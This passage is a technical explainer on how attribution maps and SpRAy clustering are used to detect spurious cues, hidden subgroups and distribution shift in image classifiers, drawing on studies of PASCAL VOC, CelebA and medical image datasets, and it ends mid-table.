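# Using attribution maps to diagnose data gaps and distribution shift in classifiers

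## What attribution maps measure, and what they can say about data

An attribution map assigns each part of an input a number for how much that part contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts are pixels or larger regions in a photograph, or columns in a table. Researchers developed these maps to explain single predictions of neural networks, which use too many learned weights for a person to follow the calculation. Practitioners have since used the same maps to examine data, looking for signs that a training set lacked something, that a new input is unusual, or that a model will do badly once it is deployed.

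A classifier takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, where each feature $x_i$ might be the brightness of one pixel, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A detector for a single class compares its one score $f(x)$ with a threshold. The score is the raw number before the model converts it into a probability. An attribution map splits this score into contributions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one for each feature. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "attribution map" for these contributions arranged in the shape of the input. Software usually draws them as a heatmap over the image, with red where a feature raises the score and blue where it lowers it.

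"How much did the ear contribute?" has no answer until someone decides what would have stood there instead of the ear. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the mathematics of the field and make this choice central to it. The stand-in is the baseline $x'$: a black image, a blurred copy, the average of the training pictures. Many methods aim for contributions that add up to the difference the input makes,

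$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

a property with the name completeness. Without it, a phrase such as "60% of the score" has no clear meaning.

### Seven ways to split a score

The input gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Many implementations keep only the gradient's absolute value, which discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which is easy to mistake for how much that input contributed. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose total value in ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, so the next dollar should go into $x_2$. But for someone who invested 100,000 dollars in $x_1$ and 1,000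 in $x_2$, $x_1$ accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and $x_2$ for only 10,000.

Gradient times input gives those capital figures directly:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Scoring pixels by their gradients treats the network as if it were linear, according to *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023). But networks are not linear, and their scores tend to flatten out. Once a picture contains plenty of evidence for a horse, a little more barely changes the score. The gradient is then close to zero, so the pixels that raised the score get little credit.

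Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over a straight line from the baseline to the input, in practice at some 20 to 300 points:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the score's rate of change is the sum over features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the gradient, and integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in score. However, a pixel that equals its baseline value gets exactly zero attribution, whatever its role. With a black baseline, for example, the map omits a black horse's coat.

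Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings. Write $N$ for the set of all features, and $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. An exact answer needs $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20 features, so most software samples the orders instead. Evaluating $v(S)$ is the harder problem, because a model cannot run on a partial row and the missing columns have to be filled. One option is to take values from other rows, whether or not they fit the columns present;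 another is to draw only values that are plausible given those columns. When columns are correlated, the two options generally give different Shapley values for the same model and prediction.

Occlusion needs no theory. Cover a patch $p$ of the picture with the baseline, run the model again, and record the drop:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered}).$$

Sliding a grey square across the image gives a full map, which depends a lot on the size of the square. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the main subject of the photograph stood out only with the larger squares.

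Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score at the network's output and hands it back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units $i$ that fed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight between the two units. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the pixel values add up to $f(x)$. Practical versions adjust the rule. The common ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and Ancona and colleagues prove that in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs (units that pass positive values and block negative ones) this version is equivalent to gradient times input.

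Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, image models that slide small filters over the picture. It stops at the last convolutional layer, where each filter $k$ has left a coarse grid of activations $A^k$ with $Z$ cells. It weights every grid by its average gradient and adds the grids up:

$$L_{(i,j)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{(i,j)}\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{(i,j)}}.$$

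Software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The outer ReLU removes all negative evidence, and the map's values do not sum to the score, so a region's share of the heat in a Grad-CAM map does not measure its share of the prediction.

Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, ε-LRP and occlusion all give the same attributions on a linear model with a zero baseline. The methods differ once features interact. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline give each feature ½. With the baseline at $(1, 0)$, integrated gradients gives everything to $x_2$. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because removing either one reduces the product to zero, so the attributions add up to 2 even though the score is 1. All of these results are calculated correctly, despite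 their disagreement. Real networks contain many such interactions, and Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Gaps, shifts and cues

One fault that people hope to find with these maps is a data gap, which is a class, subgroup or feature that will occur in use but is absent or rare in the training data. For example, a horse detector trained without photographs of foals has a data gap.

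Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Write $p(x)$ for how often each input occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ for the chance that the correct label of input $x$ is $y$. Covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$. For example, a stable that used to send studio portraits to a horse detector might start sending phone snapshots taken at dusk, while the definition of a horse stays the same. Concept shift changes $p(y \mid x)$. If the customer decides that ponies no longer count as horses, the same picture of a pony now has a different correct label. An input unlike anything in the training data, such as a chest X-ray that someone uploads to the horse detector by mistake, is out-of-distribution (OOD).

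A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. A standard example is snow behind a wolf, one of many cited by Delzer and Bender (2026) in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They note that neural networks tend to learn simple features that are easy to fit, and a white background is simpler than the outline of a wolf. A subgroup is the examples of a class that share some further property, such as wolves on grass. When a cue is strong, the subgroup without it is small, and a network can memorise those few examples and still rely on the cue for the rest.

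The loss of a spurious cue has features of both covariate shift and concept shift. If wolves start to appear on grass, the correct label for any complete picture stays the same, so this is a covariate shift. But the probability that a picture *with snow* shows a wolf has changed, so for a model that relies only on snow, the effect is much like a concept shift.

Ordinary testing misses this kind of fault because developers usually take the test set from the same collection as the training set. The test pictures then also show wolves against snow, and, as Delzer and Bender point out, accuracy looks fine until the model is used somewhere else.

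Attribution maps are a possible second check. People use them to find gaps and cues in the training data, to flag outliers as they arrive, and to anticipate failure before errors accumulate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) lists closely related uses for explanations: exposing hidden bias in training data, spotting wrong labels where the explanations for a model disagree, and following changes in a stream of data. It also cautions that a map shows where the evidence lies but leaves the viewer to interpret it. If the map highlights a young person's teeth, for example, the cue could be their whiteness or the smile.

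### The horse and the copyright tag

A toy detector is enough to show how much the viewer has to supply. It scores each photograph by

$$f = 2 \times \text{shape} + 3 \times \text{tag},$$

where shape is 1 if the picture contains the outline of a horse and 0 otherwise, and tag is 1 if a photographer's copyright tag sits in the corner. Above 2.5 it answers "horse". (The tag is not far-fetched: Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a real classifier with this habit.) The model is linear, so with a zero baseline the methods that measure contribution agree on the split.

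| Photograph | Score | Answer | Share of score on the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 5 | horse (right) | 60% |
| Horse without tag | 2 | not a horse (wrong) | 0% |
| Car with tag | 3 | horse (wrong) | 100% |
| Car without tag | 0 | not a horse (right) | no score to split |

The map that looks faulty comes from a correct prediction, while the map for the untagged horse, which the detector misses, lies wholly on the animal. Debugging by looking at the errors first can therefore mislead. A reviewer who examines only the missed horses will find clean maps on all of them and might reasonably conclude that the detector responds to the horse itself and just needs a lower threshold.

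The tagged car would reveal the fault immediately, since its map highlights only the tag. But the fault arose because tags appeared on horses and not on cars, so a test set from the same source has no tagged cars. If half of its photographs show horses, and 80% of the horses carry the tag, the detector gets every car and every tagged horse right, for an accuracy of 90%. Without the tags, it misses every horse, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

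A different method, the input gradient, would have shown the reviewer the weight on the tag, because it is 2 for shape and 3 for tag on all four photographs, including the missed horse. This works only because the toy example has a ready-made feature called "tag". In a real photograph without a tag, the corner is just grass, and the gradient there measures how the classifier's output changes when the grass gets slightly brighter.

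The map shows more when the baseline is the average of the training set, where shape is 0.5 and tag is 0.4, instead of zero. For the missed horse, shape now contributes $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$ and tag contributes $3 \times (0 - 0.4) = -1.2$, so the missing tag appears as a large blue patch. But the 0.4 is the frequency of tags in the training data, which somebody had to count and put into the baseline, so using this baseline already means comparing the photograph with others.

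### From one map to a claim about the data

Any attribution map depends only on the model $f$, the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$. Unless the baseline is derived from the training set, the training set can affect the map only through $f$, and many different training sets could produce the same $f$. A weight of 3 on the tag might come from a training set in which 80% of the horses had tags, or 95%, or a lower percentage if the learning procedure strongly favors simple cues. A map therefore describes the model at one input, not how often anything occurred in training, so any inference from maps to data requires comparing maps across inputs, dates or models.

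Comparing inputs takes the least work. One can compare the maps of tagged and untagged horses, or paint out the tag and run the detector again, which lowers the score from 5 to 2, below the threshold. Methods with completeness help here because contributions that add up over pixels also add up over regions, as Lapuschkin and colleagues point out for LRP. One can therefore compute the bottom corner's share of the score for every picture in a collection and see which pictures stand out. These comparisons establish that the model uses the tag, but someone still has to count tags in the training set to learn whether they go with horses there.

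Comparing maps from different dates can reveal that inputs have changed. If 80% of horse photographs carry the tag at launch and none do a year later, the tag's average contribution on horses falls from 2.4 to 0. Comparing maps doesn't reveal a concept shift such as the customer reclassifying ponies, because the pictures and the model stay the same, and so do the maps. Longo and colleagues suggest that tracking explanations over time could reveal changes in the task itself, but for a fixed model that can work only if the pictures change along with the labels.

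Comparing models is the most direct test of a claim about training data, because the experimenter can control what each model learned from. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran this test on 4,800 photographs of cats and as many of dogs. They made three versions of the data that differed only in which images carried a translucent watermark. In the first, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a spurious cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each version, then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two variants of LRP, to the same test images with and without the watermark.

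The networks had learned different things, which Clark and colleagues measured by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random dog above a random cat (0.5 is chance). For networks trained with the spurious cue, AUROC fell from 0.92 on matching test data to 0.79 on the balanced data. For networks trained on the balanced data, it stayed at about 0.89 on all three test sets.

The maps differed little between the three cases. In each, the pixels in the watermark's area received roughly twice the average attribution when the mark was present and about the average when it was absent. Whether the mark was present in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether it had been a class cue or unrelated to the class in training explained 2% to 3%. The mark received the most attribution in networks trained without watermarks. Brightness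 was evidently part of the reason, because when the experimenters reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high numbers, gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines) and ε-LRP gave the marked area less attribution instead of more.

A highlighted watermark is therefore compatible with a training set where the mark was a cue, one where it was harmless, and one where it never occurred. These cases call for opposite repairs, or for none. Clark and colleagues took absolute values before measuring, so their ratio could not distinguish a mark that pushed every picture towards "dog" from one that pushed some pictures towards it and others away. A signed measure might have separated the cases better. All five methods did give slightly more weight to the mark when it was a cue, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. But detecting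 it took thousands of maps and a set of control models, and changing the test set had already exposed the same fault as a 13-point drop in AUROC.

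## Clustering the maps of a whole dataset to find hidden subgroups

The toy detector's copyright tag comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs for recognising 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures have the tag of one online photo archive near the bottom edge. Researchers used the benchmark for almost a decade before someone discovered the tag by going through heatmaps by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy, 2019) to make such searches easier. It clusters the heatmaps of a whole class so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each cluster.

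The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older design than a deep network. It records edge patterns in small patches, summarises them separately for eight areas of the picture (the whole, three strips and four quarters), and feeds the summaries to a linear classifier. This layout probably encouraged the model to rely on the tag, because a tag that always sits in the same area gets its own entries in the summary and therefore its own weights. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a neural network that they fine-tuned after it had learned from ImageNet, a far larger photo collection. The two models performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which is high when a detector ranks the pictures with horses above all others, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the network.

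Removing the tag from a horse picture made the Fisher vector model miss the horse but barely changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the Fisher vector model classify it as a horse. Across the test set, that model also detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones. That comparison alone would be weak evidence, since pictures from one archive may share other features, such as pose or lighting. Adding or removing the tag avoids this problem because the rest of the picture stays the same.

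### From maps to clusters

SpRAy computes an LRP map for every picture of a class and shrinks the maps to a common size. On PASCAL, this was a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each holding the sum of the relevance inside it. Each map $h_i$ is then a list of 400 numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how differently the classifier distributed its evidence over the two pictures. Grids of 5 by 5 and 50 by 50 gave much the same clusters.

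The next step turns the distances into a graph with one node per map. A common choice for the strength of the link between two maps is the Gaussian kernel,

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how far apart two maps can be and still count as similar. On PASCAL, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a simpler rule. They linked two maps with weight 1 if either was among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other, with $k = \log n$ for $n$ maps, and left all other pairs unlinked.

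From the weights comes the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$, where $W$ holds the weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each map's total link strength. Its eigenvalues are useful because of an identity. If $u$ assigns one number $u_i$ to each map, then

$$u^\top L u = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(u_i - u_j)^2,$$

so the result is small when strongly linked maps receive similar numbers. Suppose the graph falls into two groups with no links between them. Giving every map in one group the same number, and every map in the other group a different number, then costs nothing. This produces a second eigenvalue of zero, next to the one that every graph has. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected groups.

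Real groups have a few weak links between them, which lift the extra eigenvalues slightly above zero. The analyst therefore looks for the eigengap, a sudden jump in the sorted list of eigenvalues, and counts the eigenvalues before it. An ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means then assigns each map to a cluster, using the map's entries in the first few eigenvectors. Finally, the analyst looks at some pictures from each cluster to work out what they have in common.

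Four maps are enough to see the procedure work. Reduce each to two numbers, the share of relevance on the object and the share in the corner:

$$A = (0.9, 0.1),\quad B = (0.8, 0.2),\quad C = (0.1, 0.9),\quad D = (0.2, 0.8).$$

The squared distance between $A$ and $B$ is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, their similarity is $\exp(-0.02/0.18) \approx 0.895$. Between $A$ and $C$ the squared distance is 1.28 and the similarity only 0.001. Leaving out each map's similarity to itself, which has no effect on the Laplacian, the full matrix is

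$$W \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.895 & 0.001 & 0.004\\ 0.895 & 0 & 0.004 & 0.018\\ 0.001 & 0.004 & 0 & 0.895\\ 0.004 & 0.018 & 0.895 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The large entries form two blocks, $A$ with $B$ and $C$ with $D$. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian are 0, 0.028, 1.80 and 1.81. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.028 is roughly $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$, and its signs separate the maps that highlight the object from those that highlight the corner.

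The number of clusters depends on the width $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 3$, every similarity exceeds 0.93 and the four maps form a single cluster. With $\sigma = 0.03$, even $A$ and $B$ have a similarity of about 0.00001, so each map forms its own cluster.

### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's horse maps indicated four clusters. In one, the evidence lay on a horse and its rider, and in another, it lay on the hurdles and other equipment of a show-jumping course. The third contained tagged pictures in portrait format, and the fourth contained tagged pictures in landscape format. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves, or the neural network's maps of them, they found only one connected group. The four clusters therefore reflect how the Fisher vector model used the pictures, not just how the pictures look.

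The tag occupies two clusters because its position in the shrunken grid differs between the two formats. The grid records little besides position, so a tag in a fixed corner is close to the easiest case for the method. A cue whose position varied from image to image could easily end up scattered across many clusters or form no cluster at all.

The hurdle cluster is a subgroup that nobody had labelled. A person has to decide whether it is also a fault. A hurdle is not part of a horse, but using hurdles might help a detector meant for sorting show-jumping photographs.

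SpRAy can also suggest which classes to inspect first. A very small second eigenvalue means that a class almost splits into separate groups, so Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked all 20 classes by it. For the Fisher vector model, horses came first and boats second, with a clear gap before the next class. The boat maps showed that the model relied on water in the lower part of the picture. A boat that hid some of the water counted as evidence against "boat", and the model labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. An analyst comparing the average precision of the two models would instead have started with birds, dogs and sheep, on which the Fisher vector model was far worse than the network.

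The tag was already known when Lapuschkin and colleagues ran these analyses, so finding it again was a check on the method. SpRAy's new finding was that the neural network used the padding around aeroplane photographs. The network accepted only square inputs, so its developers had shrunk each photograph and filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at its edge. For a plane in flight, this usually produces smooth blue bands above and below the picture. Manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed the network's use of these bands, but a small cluster of aeroplane maps with relevance along the top and bottom borders revealed it.

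Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion by filling the strips differently. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score of aeroplane pictures, random noise the most and plain sky blue the least. On pictures without an aeroplane, sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score. The effect was stronger for landscape pictures, whose strips lie at the top and bottom, than for portrait pictures, whose strips lie at the sides. The network might therefore falsely detect aeroplanes when a camera points at an empty sky. But most of its evidence for aeroplanes still came from the planes themselves, so a distinct cluster does not measure how much harm a cue does.

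This is good evidence that the method can find something new, because the clusters suggested a specific fault and a separate experiment confirmed it. We can't tell how many faults the method missed, because nobody has a complete list of the cues in PASCAL.

### Ranking the classes of a large dataset

Reading eigenvalue plots is manageable for 20 classes, but the usual version of ImageNet has 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, replaced this step with a score for how cleanly the maps of a class separate. They cluster the maps several times and compare two quantities for each result. The between-cluster scatter is large when the cluster averages $\mu_k$ lie far from the overall average $\mu$, and the within-cluster scatter is large when the members of a cluster lie far from their own average:

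$$S^{(b)} = \sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top, \qquad S^{(w)} = \sum_k \sum_{x_i \in c_k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top.$$

Here $x_i$ is a map's row of eigenvector entries and $c_k$ is a cluster. Fisher discriminant analysis finds the directions in which the scatter between clusters is largest relative to the scatter within them. The class's score, $\tau$, is the average separability over all the clusterings.

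For simplicity, this example uses the four toy maps directly. The sensible split into $\{A, B\}$ and $\{C, D\}$ gives a between-cluster scatter of 0.49 and a within-cluster scatter of 0.02 along the line that separates the clusters, so the ratio is 24.5. Pairing $A$ with $C$ and $B$ with $D$ gives two clusters with identical averages, so the ratio is zero.

An analyst can then start with the classes that have the highest $\tau$. Anders and colleagues applied this approach to ImageNet, to a collection of face photographs and to a collection of skin-lesion images, and report biases and artifacts in all three. They point out that telling an artifact from a legitimate feature often takes expert knowledge.

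The ranking finds only cues that are present in some pictures of a class and absent from others, so a class with a low score can still have a fault. If every horse in a dataset carried the tag and the classifier always relied on it, all the maps would highlight the same corner and form one compact cluster. The class would get a low $\tau$ even though its classifier had the worst possible version of the fault.

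### When the subgroup has ten members

The reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender gives SpRAy a much harder test. They knew which cue each dataset contained and which images carried it, so they could count the method's mistakes. They used five image datasets, each with two classes:

- **Squares** consists of synthetic pictures of a small red square. The classifier has to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
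- **Smiling** asks whether a celebrity is smiling. Every picture has a watermark, and the cue is how opaque it is.
- **Blond** asks whether a celebrity has blond hair, with the person's gender as the cue.
- **Camelyon17** contains microscope images of healthy tissue and of breast cancer metastases. The cue is the colour cast, which differs between the two hospitals that supplied the slides.
- **Follicles** contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, which correlate with size. Size is the cue because experts go by the layers of cells.

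For the first four, Delzer and Bender drew 1,000 images, half from each class. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the cue and 98% of the other had the opposite value. This left 490 images in each common group and 10 in each rare one, 8 for training and 2 for validation. In the asymmetric version, the cue split one class evenly, 250 to 250, and only the other class had a rare group of 10. Follicles kept its natural proportions, in which the smallest group made up about 8% of the images.

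The networks learned the cues thoroughly. On symmetric Squares, one network had 97.5% accuracy on the validation images, but 51.1% on a test set with groups of equal size and 1.8% on the worst group.

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to recover the groups. They took maps from inside the network as well as from its input, because a colour cast covers the same pixels as the tissue and would not stand out in an ordinary heatmap. The table shows how many images SpRAy assigned to each rare group and what share of those assignments were correct.

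| Dataset and version | Images assigned to rare groups | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | no usable result | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 11 in one class, no usable result in the other | 73% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 11 | 82% |
| Blond, both versions | no usable result | – |
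| Follicles | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

(The text of the study lists symmetric Smiling among the failures, but its tables give results for that version and leave the asymmetric one blank.)

These numbers make the method look better than it is. Automatic clustering of the maps almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They also tried many settings and knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone who did not know the cue, or whether there was one, could get the same results. The appearance of the heatmaps did not help identify the right settings either. Easily readable maps often gave poor clusters on the celebrity pictures, and some ugly maps gave excellent clusters on Squares.

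SpRAy put 30 images in the group of non-smiling faces with an opaque watermark. The percentages imply that 6 of them belonged there, out of 10 in the data. As labels, these assignments are less accurate than calling every non-smiling face "common group", which would have been right for 98% of them, against about 94% for SpRAy. But the group is a good start for an engineer who is willing to look through 30 pictures, since it contains 60% of the rare cases in only 6% of the class.

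### Why a rare group may form no cluster

A cluster appears only if its members resemble each other more than they resemble everything else. The fourth toy map might be $(0.5, 0.5)$ instead of $(0.2, 0.8)$ if the classifier used both the tag and the horse in that picture. Its similarity to $C$, the other tagged picture, would then drop to 0.17, below its similarity of 0.37 to $B$. It would join the horses, leaving $C$ alone and looking like any other outlier. With 200 tagged pictures, some maps would fall between these two and hold the group together, but with ten there may be none in between.

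The nearest-neighbour graph makes this worse, because every map must link to $k$ others. If a group has $k$ or fewer maps, each of them must link to at least one map in the majority, however distinctive the group is. Under the $k = \log n$ rule that Lapuschkin and colleagues used, $k$ is about 6 for a class of 500 images, so a group of five has to link to the majority, though a group of ten can just about stay separate.

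The features a classifier relies on may also vary unusually widely from one rare image to another. Most of Delzer and Bender's networks had memorised their training images, including the eight in each rare group, and classified them all correctly. If a network recognises one rare image by an earring and another by a patch of wall, their maps are unlikely to look alike.

SpRAy can also group images by a pattern other than the one being tested. In symmetric Camelyon17, a black bar covered part of a few slides from one hospital, and by chance all of these slides showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar, which stood out more than the colour cast. On Blond, the clusters often followed the colour of the background instead of the person's gender. Delzer and Bender count both as failures, which is fair for a test of whether SpRAy finds a given cue. But the networks may have used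 the bar and the background, and these findings would then be useful to someone looking for any fault. Delzer and Bender could not check whether the networks used these features because they had no labels for them.

It is hard to say how much of the trouble comes from group size alone. Ten images were enough on Squares, where the cue is simple and fills the whole background. But in asymmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy did worse on the class with two equal groups of 250, where 71% and 65% of its assignments were correct, than on the rare group of 10 in the other class. So the method can fail on a subtle cue even when there are plenty of examples. The study did not repeat any dataset with larger rare groups, which would have separated the effect of group size from that of the cue's subtlety. Still, the clear successes mostly involve common patterns. The tag was on a fifth of the horses, and half of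 the zeros were red in a demonstration with handwritten digits, where SpRAy produced two clearly separate clusters.

This is a problem for finding data gaps, because the gaps that matter most are the ones with the fewest examples. A subgroup with no images in the dataset has no maps, so clustering cannot find it, whatever the kernel or grid.

### Repairing a classifier with the clusters

Finding the groups is usually a step towards correcting the model, and Delzer and Bender measured how much SpRAy's mistakes weaken that correction. Four of the correction methods they tested require a group label for each image. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of the network, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with large errors.

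P-ClArC, which Anders and colleagues introduced, works on the network's internal activations. It estimates the direction $v$ in which the cue shifts them and replaces each activation vector $a$ by

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z,$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without the cue and $v$ has length 1. Every image then has the same value along $v$, so the later layers can no longer tell whether the cue was present. This is harmless only if the network represents the features it should use in other directions. RR-ClArC uses the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.

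Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels. It edits each image to change the network's answer, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If the edit only made a watermark more opaque, the teacher says no, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

The next table shows test accuracy averaged over the four groups, so that rare groups count as much as common ones. Where a cell has two numbers, the first comes from the true group labels and the second comes from SpRAy's labels.

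| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
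| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Averaged over these five datasets, each method scored between 1 and 4 percentage points lower with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. P-ClArC still improved on the uncorrected networks by about 11 points, and RR-ClArC by about 12. On Follicles, though, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels made the network worse. The averages also exclude the four of nine cases in which SpRAy produced no labels good enough to try.

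Small differences in the table mean little. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC did 7 points better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, though the two sets of labels were almost identical. Delzer and Bender attribute such differences mostly to the validation set, which had only two images from each rare group for choosing between candidate models. On Smiling, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels had produced a network about as good as the best one from true labels. But it ranked twelfth on the validation images, where two or three images could decide the order, so it was not selected.

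Delzer and Bender know of no broadly applicable alternative to SpRAy for obtaining group labels, other than labelling by hand. But their review describes one candidate, Just Train Twice, which treats the images that a first model misclassifies as stand-ins for the rare groups.

CFKD gained 21 points on average without any group labels, but did not improve on asymmetric Camelyon17. Unlike the other methods, it had a teacher, a second network trained on a version of the data with equal groups, which stood in for a human expert. A real expert would have had to judge four edited images for every original, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. However, the method creates examples for a rare group instead of having to find them. Delzer and Bender cite earlier work in which it reduced a network's reliance on a cue even when the rare groups were empty.

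## What the maps show for rare classes and under-represented groups

SpRAy searches for unlabelled rare groups. When the rare cases are labelled, researchers can compare their maps directly with those for common cases. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) does this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels for each face. About half of the faces are labelled "attractive", but only 2.3% are labelled "bald".

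Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of AFFACT, a convolutional network that answers 40 yes-or-no questions about a face at once. Both versions had the same architecture and training schedule. The unbalanced version learned from the labels as they were, while the balanced version gave extra weight to the rarer answer to each question.

For each question, the network outputs one number $z$, and a positive $z$ means "yes". Ordinary Grad-CAM explains the "yes" score, so on a face without glasses it would highlight whatever speaks for glasses. Zhang and colleagues took the gradient of $|z|$ instead, which makes the map show the evidence for the answer the network gave. They then measured how much of the heat fell where they expected the evidence to be:

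$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}\,A_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}},$$

where $A$ is the map at the size of the photograph and $B$ is 1 inside the expected region and 0 outside it. They drew the regions by hand on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and no region includes a corner of the picture. An empty map counts as $E = 0$. To make the regions fit, they used only the 10,458 test photographs that show a face from the front.

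The table shows five of the 40 attributes. "Missed" is the share of faces with the attribute that the network classified as lacking it, and "false" is the share of faces without the attribute that the network classified as having it. All figures are percentages.

| Attribute | Faces with it | Unbalanced: missed / false | Unbalanced: heat in region for "yes" / "no" | Balanced: missed / false | Balanced: heat in region for "yes" / "no" |
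|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 48.0 | 7.2 / 6.3 | 55.6 / 54.7 | 6.5 / 6.4 | 55.4 / 65.1 |
| Young | 77.9 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 33.0 / 96.2 | 13.7 / 15.1 | 73.4 / 90.0 |
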